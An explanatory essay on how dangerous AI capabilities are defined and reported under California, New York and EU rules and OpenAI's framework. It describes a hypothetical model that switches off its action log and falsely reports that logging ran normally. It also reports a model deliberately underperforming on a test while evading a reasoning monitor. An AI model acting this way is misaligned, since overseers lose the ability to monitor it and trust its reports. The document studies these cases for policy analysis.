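# Defining and classifying dangerous AI capabilities for reporting

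## What gets reported, and the parts of a definition

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, if directed or inclined to, that could materially contribute to severe harm. The usual examples are helping an untrained person build a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems unaided. The companies that train the most advanced models test for such capabilities, as do outside evaluators. Laws in the European Union and California, and from January 2027 in New York, require the companies to disclose some information about the results to the public or an authority. Readers can compare these reports only if two people with the same results would classify the model the same way, which depends largely on how the definition they apply is worded.

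Suppose a developer has finished training a model, Tern, but has not released it. Tern answers 71 per cent of the questions correctly on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, compared with an average of 54 per cent for practising virologists. In a small trial, 24 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Five of the twelve who have Tern and the internet succeed, compared with two of the twelve who have only the internet. During an unrelated coding test, Tern switches off the program that logs its actions and writes in its summary that logging ran normally. Must the developer report a dangerous capability?

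### Capability, propensity, hazard and incident

The two biology results concern what Tern can do. The switched-off log also concerns what it tends to do, which the field calls a propensity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted to help providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) comply with the EU's AI Act, treats capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text, lists fourteen kinds of capability, including offensive cyber capabilities and the capability to evade human oversight, and separately lists propensities, such as misalignment with human intent. One switched-off log is good evidence that Tern can evade oversight, at least against that logging program, but it is poor evidence of a propensity,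 because a claim about propensity is about how often Tern would do so.

Hazard and incident, by contrast, are defined in terms of harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definitions that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has proposed for common use. An AI incident occurs when developing or using an AI system, or a malfunction in it, causes at least one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to the environment, to property or to communities. The term "AI hazard" covers any event or circumstance, or a series of events, in which the same causes "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The definition of a serious AI hazard requires graver possible harms, such as death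 or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and adds a fifth kind, disruption of a community or society that may exceed its capacity to cope.

Whether Tern is a hazard in this sense depends on the words "circumstance" and "plausibly". A circumstance can last, so the definition can cover a standing condition as well as an event. Perset and Aranda count AI-related risks as hazards, to the extent that they could lead to incidents, and allow that a hazard may be present at any stage of a system's life. But they also say hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context as well as models, and Tern's operating context matters a great deal. On a guarded server with a dozen volunteers, Tern may plausibly lead to no incident. If the developer posted it for anyone to download, the hazard would be much larger even though the capability had not changed. The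 definition does not specify a probability for "plausibly", and the paper leaves the judgement of seriousness to each jurisdiction.

Sources differ in how they classify near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD definitions count them as hazards. The AI Incidents Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes them together with actual harms, so a near miss filed there is treated as something close to an incident.

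### Why a capability fits badly in a scheme built for events

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collects 88 candidate criteria from four existing resources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incidents Database, a portal of product recalls, and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the news. The candidates include the date of occurrence, the severity and type of harm, the people affected, and the economic sector where the system was deployed. The paper keeps 29 of the 88 and makes seven of those mandatory.

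Most of these have no obvious entry for Tern. Its ability with viruses may have emerged during training, the developer measured it weeks later, and it will persist as long as a copy of the model exists. There is no victim or sector to name. Questions about the type of model are easy to answer, but they would be just as easy to answer for a harmless model.

Timing is also harder to define for a capability than for an event. A law can count days from when someone learns of an event, but people usually learn of a capability gradually, through a surprising score, a repeat of the test, a trial and an argument about the trial. A capability can also increase after it is measured, through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. The European Commission's Code addresses this by listing material changes of these three kinds among the grounds for revising a report that a company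 has already filed.

### Who reports what, to whom and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, and the Code describes one way to meet them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, according to The Next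 Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026).

| Scheme | What sets off the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release | The public |
| | Internal use of frontier models (large developers) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Office of Emergency Services |
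| | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| | Discovery that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | Release, as in California | Before or at release | The public |
| | Internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
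| | A determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | The same office |
| | Imminent risk, as in California | 24 hours | A suitable authority |
| EU, Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market | By that date, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | The EU's AI Office |
| | Grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | An update within a reasonable time, and before release if the developer changed the model deliberately | The AI Office |
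| | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate duty to report serious incidents involving what the Act calls high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that article excludes general-purpose models, so a developer in Tern's position should not rely on Article 73 for its deadlines.

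Neither of Tern's biology results is a critical safety incident in California or New York. Both states' statutes recognise the same four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm: death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury resulting from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Developers do not have to report the emergence of a capability as an incident, even though one of the California Legislature's reasons for incident reporting was to let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge".

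Tern's disabling of the log might be a reportable incident. The fourth kind of incident is a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This category applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Nobody designed the coding test to get Tern to disable a log, so the exception does not seem to apply. If the same thing had happened in a test built for the purpose, the developer would not have had to report it. The exception is sensible because without it, the developers who look hardest for deception would have the most incidents to report. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether one disabled log shows "materially increased" risk. The answer also determines when the report is due. If an engineer reads the log on a Tuesday and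 a committee reaches its conclusion three weeks later, New York's 72 hours may already have begun on the Tuesday.

The biology results reach the authorities more slowly. If the large developer that built Tern is using it internally, the company must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. When the developer releases Tern, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Most companies already publish similar information in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. SB 53 accepts a system card as compliance. Some companies also publish risk reports, in which they argue at more length that the remaining risks are acceptable.

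Both state laws let companies set the thresholds. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. California can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow that framework, so the company's own definition has legal force. But another company may adopt a different definition, and the ban on false or misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore publish opposite conclusions about whether their models have such capabilities, without either breaking the law.

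The EU's arrangement depends less on the developer's conclusion. Under the European Commission's Code, the report on a model must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who doubts the developer's conclusion can therefore see some of the evidence behind it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a law firm's commentary, notes, however, that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting incidents.

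### The parts of a definition

Suppose Tern's developer has written this definition into its framework: a model has a dangerous biological capability if it gives novices significant help towards making a biological weapon, beyond what is publicly available. Lind, on the developer's safety team, and Okoro, at an outside evaluator, both apply the definition honestly to the two biology results.

Lind and Okoro first disagree about the indicators, the observable signs that count as evidence of the capability. The definition doesn't list any. Lind counts the written test as an indicator because Tern outscored the virologists on it. Okoro replies that answering questions about laboratory work is a different skill from helping a novice do it, and counts only the trial.

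The words "beyond what is publicly available" are an exclusion, a condition that removes a case from the definition even when an indicator is present. (SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has an exclusion of the same type.) Okoro is inclined to apply the exclusion because nearly every fact in Tern's answers appears in some published paper. Lind points out that no paper contains the corrections Tern made to a volunteer's failed attempt, in the order the volunteer needed them.

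Another part of a definition is the baseline, meaning what people could do without the model. Two of the twelve volunteers with only the internet succeeded, so Tern's uplift, the improvement due to the model, was 25 percentage points. But "the internet" now includes other companies' chatbots. If the comparison group had used one of those and four had succeeded, the uplift would have been about 8 points, even though Tern itself was the same.

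"Significant" is the threshold at which help counts as dangerous. A reporter can describe the same trial as a gain of 25 points or as a success rate two and a half times as high, and the second sounds much more significant. Some definitions set the threshold by comparison with other models. The AI Act, for example, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This kind of threshold rises as competitors improve, so a model can fall below it while remaining just as able to do harm.

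Even with all this settled, Lind and Okoro would need a rule for combining the indicators. Under an any-indicator rule, where one sign is sufficient, the written test alone could be enough to flag Tern. If the rule required both signs, whether Tern is flagged would depend on the trial. The definition doesn't include such a rule, and a third reporter might reasonably make an overall judgement from all the evidence.

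The remaining issue is the standard of proof, which matters a great deal with 24 volunteers. If Tern made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 19 times in 100 (by Fisher's exact test, the standard calculation for small groups). Okoro wants that figure below 5 in 100 before calling the capability present. Lind asks only whether its presence is more likely than not, and thinks it is. The trial cannot show that the capability is absent either, because a 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift runs from roughly minus 11 to plus 54 percentage points. The reporting rules also differ on how sure a reporter must be. New York's 72 hours can begin with a reasonable belief, and the Code's deadlines for incidents apply once a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause, while California's statute refers only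 to discovering an incident.

So Lind flags Tern and Okoro does not, and neither has made a mistake. The developer could have prevented this without settling all six parts of the definition. If the framework had named the written test as sufficient, set the threshold at the virologists' average and dropped the exclusion, Lind and Okoro would have filed the same classification whatever they thought of the trial. They would have done so even if the written test were a bad guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory.

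## Definitions that need only one sufficient indicator

If Tern's developer had made the written test sufficient by itself, it would have adopted a small any-indicator rule. The general form is "flag the model if A or B or C", where each letter stands for an indicator. A reporter who establishes A can flag the model without results for B and C. Clearing the model takes more work, because the reporter must rule out all three indicators. If two tests are negative and the third is unfinished, the reporter can neither flag the model nor clear it. Under an all-indicator rule ("A and B and C"), one negative result is enough to clear the model, while flagging it takes three positive results.

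### Why one indicator might be enough

One argument for the any-indicator rule is that a model can become dangerous in more than one way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains when the company's models need extra safeguards, sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Four of the six thresholds offer alternatives joined by "or". In biology, for example, a model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can make a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. A rule that required both abilities would miss a model that could help an expert develop a new threat but not make one by itself, as well as a model that could make a known threat by itself but might be unable to invent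 a new one.

The self-improvement threshold uses "or" for a different reason. Its two conditions are an early and a late sign of much the same ability, so if both were required, the threshold could not be met until the late sign appeared. The early sign, which OpenAI labels a leading indicator, is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign, a lagging indicator, is progress at about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months.

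Tests also tend to understate what a model can do. The framework treats the result of any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better prompts and tools may draw out more later. Refusals lower scores too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 60-question test of practical knowledge related to biological threats. Astra scored 63 per cent, below OpenAI's warning level of 80 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90 per cent. A model could also hide its ability. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on another test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, and a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong. A low score on one test is therefore a weak reason to disregard a high score on another.

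The last argument is that missing a dangerous capability could do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A false alarm mostly wastes time and money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. After concluding that Astra might be Critical, the company extended this monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

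Whether a miss is bad enough to justify the extra false alarms depends on how often each error occurs. False alarms can also harm security. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). If a mistaken flag had delayed such a model by six months, attackers would have had six more months to find the same flaws.

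### OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working code to exploit them. A hardened system is one whose makers or operators have added protections against attack. The second condition is that, given only a high-level goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

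To satisfy either condition, a model must meet every requirement listed in it. A model that finds serious zero-days in only one hardened program does not satisfy the exploit condition, and neither does one that needs an expert to point it at the right part of the code. Either condition is enough on its own, but both are hard to meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, describes the Critical threshold as extremely high.

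A model could meet either condition without meeting the other. It might find flaws in every major browser but be unable to move through a company's network unnoticed. Another model might get into a well-defended bank by combining stolen passwords, forged emails and known flaws in a way nobody had tried, without finding any zero-days. Under the 2025 framework, if a model met either condition, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

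### The classification of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives both conditions and bases the announcement on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that Astra had met the threshold, but OpenAI still tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

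On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the stronger finding that Astra meets the threshold. It is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level. Part of the evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, the patch that fixed the flaw and a short description of the bug, and tries to write a working exploit. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one.

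The company therefore built a newer set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days in the process. This is better evidence than the perfect score, but both sets start from known flaws. They therefore mostly measure a skill that the exploit condition requires, rather than whether a model meets it.

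The expert-led assessments come much closer. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, along with standard research tools. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and built a working exploit in 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the released version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. Astra produced a working exploit for the kernel within 12 hours.

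The system card OpenAI released with Astra on September 3 includes results from Irregular, an outside security company. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded at least once in nine of them, with an average success rate of 59 per cent. Of the tests in the card, those scenarios come closest to testing the attack condition, but OpenAI does not explain how novel the strategies were or how well the targets were defended.

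Neither the September 1 post nor the system card specifies which condition Astra met. The post describes the evidence and then concludes, "All together", that Astra meets the threshold. The system card repeats both conditions and bases the finding on "our evaluations". Astra most likely met the exploit condition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, explains Critical in plain language as the ability to find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That is close to the exploit condition, and it leaves out carrying an attack through to a goal. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also describes the threshold using only the exploit condition.

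OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason for not choosing between the two conditions. A company can be confident that at least one of two conditions holds without being confident about either. If it thought each had a 60 per cent chance of being true, and that the two were independent, it should be 84 per cent sure that at least one was true. The framework also calls for a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. In it, OpenAI promises to publish its evaluations and its reasons for deploying a model, subject to redaction, but does not promise to name the condition a model has met.

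Still, readers lose a good deal when the report doesn't say which condition the model met. The manager of a hospital network who learns only that Astra is Critical can't tell which defenses to prioritize. If Astra met the exploit condition, the manager should expect many newly discovered flaws and prepare to install patches faster. If it met the attack condition, detecting and containing intruders becomes more urgent, because a new strategy may not depend on any flaw that a patch would fix.

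A classification that doesn't state which condition was met is also difficult to check. If an outside evaluator finds that Astra usually fails at long attacks, that result contradicts a classification based on the attack condition but not one based on the exploit condition. Comparing models is harder too. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also classifies GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, but the shared label doesn't show whether the two models meet the same condition. Two reporters could file the same classification for Astra while rejecting each other's grounds, and anyone measuring the consistency of reporting by comparing labels would count that as agreement.

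### An earlier definition: Executive Order 14110

The US government had used a similar structure before. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that met all of several requirements. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it would.

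The order gave three examples of such danger, any one of which was enough: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. Because the words "such as" introduced the list, a danger that was not on it could also qualify a model. This made the definition less likely to become outdated, but it also meant that a developer could not clear a model by checking only the three examples.

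A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards meant to prevent users from using the dangerous ability. This makes sense in a definition of capability, because users may get around safeguards and anyone who steals the model may remove them. The rule also prevents a developer from arguing that a model which refuses to help with weapons is unable to help with them.

Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the order's reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a figure California later adopted), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. In practice, developers therefore didn't need to decide whether a model posed any of the three dangers in the definition. The thresholds were easy to apply, but the number of operations is a poor guide to whether a model has any of those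 dangerous capabilities.

### Vague words, easy tests and common flags

An any-indicator rule settles how to combine the indicators, but not how to decide whether a particular indicator is present. Lind and Okoro, who disagreed about Tern, could easily disagree about Astra too. Lind might count the browser and the kernel, add the phones and databases from Irregular's tests, and conclude that Astra can exploit many hardened systems. Okoro might exclude Irregular's successes because none involved a fully hardened target, and reply that two systems are not many. The threshold gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened". Some vagueness is hard to avoid, since defences improve and a fixed list of protections would soon be out of date. But if Okoro also finds the evidence on the attack condition too thin, the two will file different reports.

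OpenAI's own classifications illustrate the problem. On August 10, three days after the first announcement about Astra, the company released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that staff had used the model to find two previously unknown V8 flaws that an attacker could combine, at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database, and more than 400 in an operating system's kernel. Yet OpenAI rated the model High, not Critical. That may well be right, perhaps because the model needed more human direction than Astra or its targets were less hardened. But the post says only that the model had not improved enough on GPT-5.6 Sol to reach Critical, so an outsider trying to apply the threshold the same way would not know which requirement the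 model had failed to meet.

OpenAI's paraphrases also blur the difference between the two levels. The framework's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, but OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes High as the ability either to develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems" or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Nine months later, the company used the phrase "well-protected systems" to explain Critical. Readers relying on these summaries would have to distinguish High from Critical mainly by the number of systems and the amount of human guidance.

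Easy tests have the opposite problem: everyone agrees on the result, but it means little. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's models scored 27 per cent on these exercises in August 2025 and 76 per cent in November. By the time of Astra's release, OpenAI had retired its internal version of the exercises because models were scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. If the framework had made a score of 70 per cent sufficient for a flag, reporters would have agreed perfectly, but they would have flagged nearly every strong new model.

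Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, explains that most evaluations at the time were much easier than causing a catastrophe. A model that failed them was therefore probably not dangerous, but a pass was much weaker evidence that a model was dangerous. A rule that treats a pass as sufficient relies on this weaker evidence.

Too many flags also make each one less informative. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. That was prudent preparation, and a flag on every model can still trigger safeguards, but it does not help a reader decide which models deserve attention. If 95 models in 100 carry a flag, a reader learns little from seeing it on a particular model. An any-indicator rule tends towards this outcome as models improve, because adding an indicator can create new flags but never remove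 one.

### Naming the ground and choosing the indicators

Defenders of the rule can answer the problem of unexplained flags by requiring each report to state, besides the overall classification, which condition the model met, what evidence showed it, and whether the other conditions were met, not met or unsettled. These details need not help attackers. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra had compromised, and it could still have named the condition that Astra met. The requirement would also reveal when reporters had stopped testing after the first positive result, as the rule tempts them to do, because they would have to write that the other condition was untested.

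To keep easy tests from triggering a report, a definition of this kind should include only indicators that are sufficient on their own. A framework's drafters can check each indicator by asking whether they would still flag the model if every other result were negative. Working exploits for many hardened products, built without human ideas, would meet this standard, but a perfect score on ExploitBench would not, because a model might earn it partly from memory. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report a single case of smallpox, but most other events only if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes.

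No single biology test was sufficient to classify Astra as High. After OpenAI adjusted the scores for refusals, Astra exceeded the warning levels on three of the four tests relevant to the High threshold. On the fourth, which asks how to fix errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 45 per cent against a warning level of 54. Astra would therefore have been classified as High if exceeding any one warning level were enough, but not if it had to exceed all four. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, while noting that two of the tests might have become too easy and that laboratory studies with people could change the conclusion. The precaution seems reasonable because none of the four tests directly measures whether a novice could make a weapon.

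Sufficient indicators are usually expensive to test for, however. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. Few companies would want to do that for every release. OpenAI's framework partly solves this problem: the company runs cheap automated tests on every covered model, and its internal Safety Advisory Group can order deeper studies. Under an any-indicator rule, developers could use the cheap tests to choose which models get the expensive ones, without treating the cheap tests as sufficient for a flag. The cheap tests would have to be easy enough that a dangerous model is very unlikely to fail them, because a model that failed would never get the test that could have flagged it.

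With these two changes, OpenAI might have reported that Astra met the exploit condition because it had built working exploits for a released browser and a hardened kernel without human ideas, and because the company expected similar results on many other systems. OpenAI might have added that the attack condition remained unsettled after Astra succeeded in nine of ten scenarios. Okoro could still object that two products were too few to support the company's expectation, but Lind and Okoro would know exactly what they disagreed about and could test Astra on other hardened products.

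## Definitions with exclusions

Most definitions of a dangerous capability also contain exclusions. Lind and Okoro have already disagreed about one, the phrase "beyond what is publicly available" in the framework of Tern's developer. Exclusions differ in what they remove and in how easily an outsider can check them. Some of the most important ones do not look like exclusions.

### Five kinds of exclusion

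A scope exclusion depends on who is using the model and for what, regardless of what the model can do. SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A reporter can often tell whether such an exclusion applies by reading a contract.

An availability exclusion leaves out of the definition any help that people could get elsewhere. SB 53 excludes information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", as long as the other source is not a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same information. Lind would probably win the argument about Tern under this wording, because no other source contains Tern's corrections in a similar form.

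Attribution exclusions depend on how much the model contributed to the harm. SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. If thieves used Tern to translate a ransom note but broke into the bank with an ordinary hacking program, SB 53 would exclude the theft.

A baseline exclusion leaves out help that is no greater than earlier tools gave. OpenAI's High threshold in biology counts only help beyond what a novice would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The result can differ from that of an availability exclusion. If someone posted a laboratory method online in 2024, an availability exclusion would leave out Tern's explanation of it, but a baseline exclusion might not, because the explanation might go well beyond the help available in 2021.

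The last kind is the closed list, which excludes every danger its drafters did not list. Executive Order 14110 avoided this by putting "such as" before its three examples. Several more recent texts use closed lists.

### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53's definition deserves a close reading because large developers in California must assess and report catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and other legislators have borrowed the wording. (The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3261, which is not the bill Illinois enacted, repeats much of it almost word for word.) AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. Its structure is:

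- a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to
- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, **or** more than $1 billion in property damage or loss,
- **and** that the harm will arise from a single incident
- **in which** the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, **or** commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, **or** evades the control of its developer or user,
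- **unless** the risk comes from publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity, or harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Only the last item contains explicit exclusions, but the others exclude a lot too. Because of the words "single incident", a model that carried out 10,000 unconnected thefts of $200,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses without meeting the definition. The oversight condition also excludes many cases. If a skilled criminal closely supervised a model during an attack on a power grid, the attack would not fit the part of the definition that covers cyberattacks. Help with a weapon must be "expert-level", so a reporter might exclude patient, basic guidance even if that was all a novice lacked.

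By contrast, the exclusion for harm to which the model did not materially contribute seems redundant, because the definition already covers only risks that involve a material contribution. The clause may still reassure companies whose models are built into other people's products.

Even specialists can misstate this structure. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists the harm figures, weapons help, unsupervised crime and evasion of control as four alternatives. On that reading, disabling its log might be enough to include Tern, because doing so evaded its developer's control. Under the enacted text, the evasion counts only if the developer also foresees a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses from such an incident. A reporter using the summary could therefore flag Tern while a colleague using the statute cleared it.

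The same phrase can also have different meanings within one company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary risk framework, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) has likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, in addition to the older framework it is based on. A reader comparing two companies' reports needs to check which definition each one uses.

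### SB 1047 and a circular baseline

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* recounts. Drafts of SB 1047 defined a capability rather than a risk. In the April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to enable any of four kinds of harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Covered models were, roughly, those trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform as well as such models.

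The four harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of comparable severity. For cyberattacks, the draft also allowed reporters to add up damage from several related incidents, which SB 53 does not. A capability counted even if outside experts had to fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring it out, so a developer could not rely on the good behaviour of the released version.

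The baseline in this draft was a world without any covered model, including harmless ones. That comparison becomes strange once large models are ordinary office tools, because almost any complicated project, including a crime, would be harder without them. In June, the California Legislature changed the baseline to a world without any covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". A model could qualify if its developer could give reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The exemption spared the developer most of the bill's duties.

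This put harmless models back into the baseline, but it made the definition circular. Suppose that Tern is the only covered model and that it would help a novice make a weapon. If Tern is exempt, the novice still has it after every non-exempt model is taken away. The weapon is no harder to make, so Tern has no hazardous capability and qualifies for the exemption. If Tern is not exempt, it is taken away with the other non-exempt models, the weapon becomes harder to make, and Tern is hazardous. Either classification is therefore consistent with the definition. A court would no doubt have looked for a more sensible reading, but there is no basis for one in the text.

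Under the June draft, a mistaken exemption could also have spread to other models, because a developer could exempt a model whose general capability was no greater than that of another exempt model. General capability is a poor guide to a specific danger, since a model that is weaker overall may be much better at virology. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of the exemption among a committee's later amendments. The bill that reached the governor addressed models capable of causing or materially enabling "critical harms", according to Inside Global Tech.

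### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

Two federal proposals from 2026 start from California's wording. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, keeps California's casualty and damage figures and its three exclusions. In the part about weapons, it replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list.

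The bill therefore deals with public availability in two provisions that do not match. The exclusion applies only if the other source is not a foundation model, while the weapons clause has no such limit. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous chatbots to the public on the same day. Neither can use the exclusion, because the other source is a foundation model. But each can argue that its own chatbot does not meet the weapons clause, because the other company has made the same assistance publicly available. If that argument succeeded, the implicit exclusion in the weapons clause would undo the limit that the drafters wrote into the explicit one.

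Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Politico reported on October 16, 2026, that the company had been pitching it to members of Congress, and a copy soon leaked. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays the report, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from the creation or release of a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's evasion of its developer's controls.

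| | SB 1047 (2024 drafts) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | Mass casualties from weapons; $500 million for listed cyber and autonomous harms | Over 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | As SB 53 | As SB 53, and imminent |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four, with expert-level help | The same four and cyber, with help not publicly available | Biological |
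| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure | Without meaningful human oversight | As SB 53, apart from help with cyber weapons | Listed |
| Other crimes by the model | Any, if autonomous | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | As SB 53 | Not listed |
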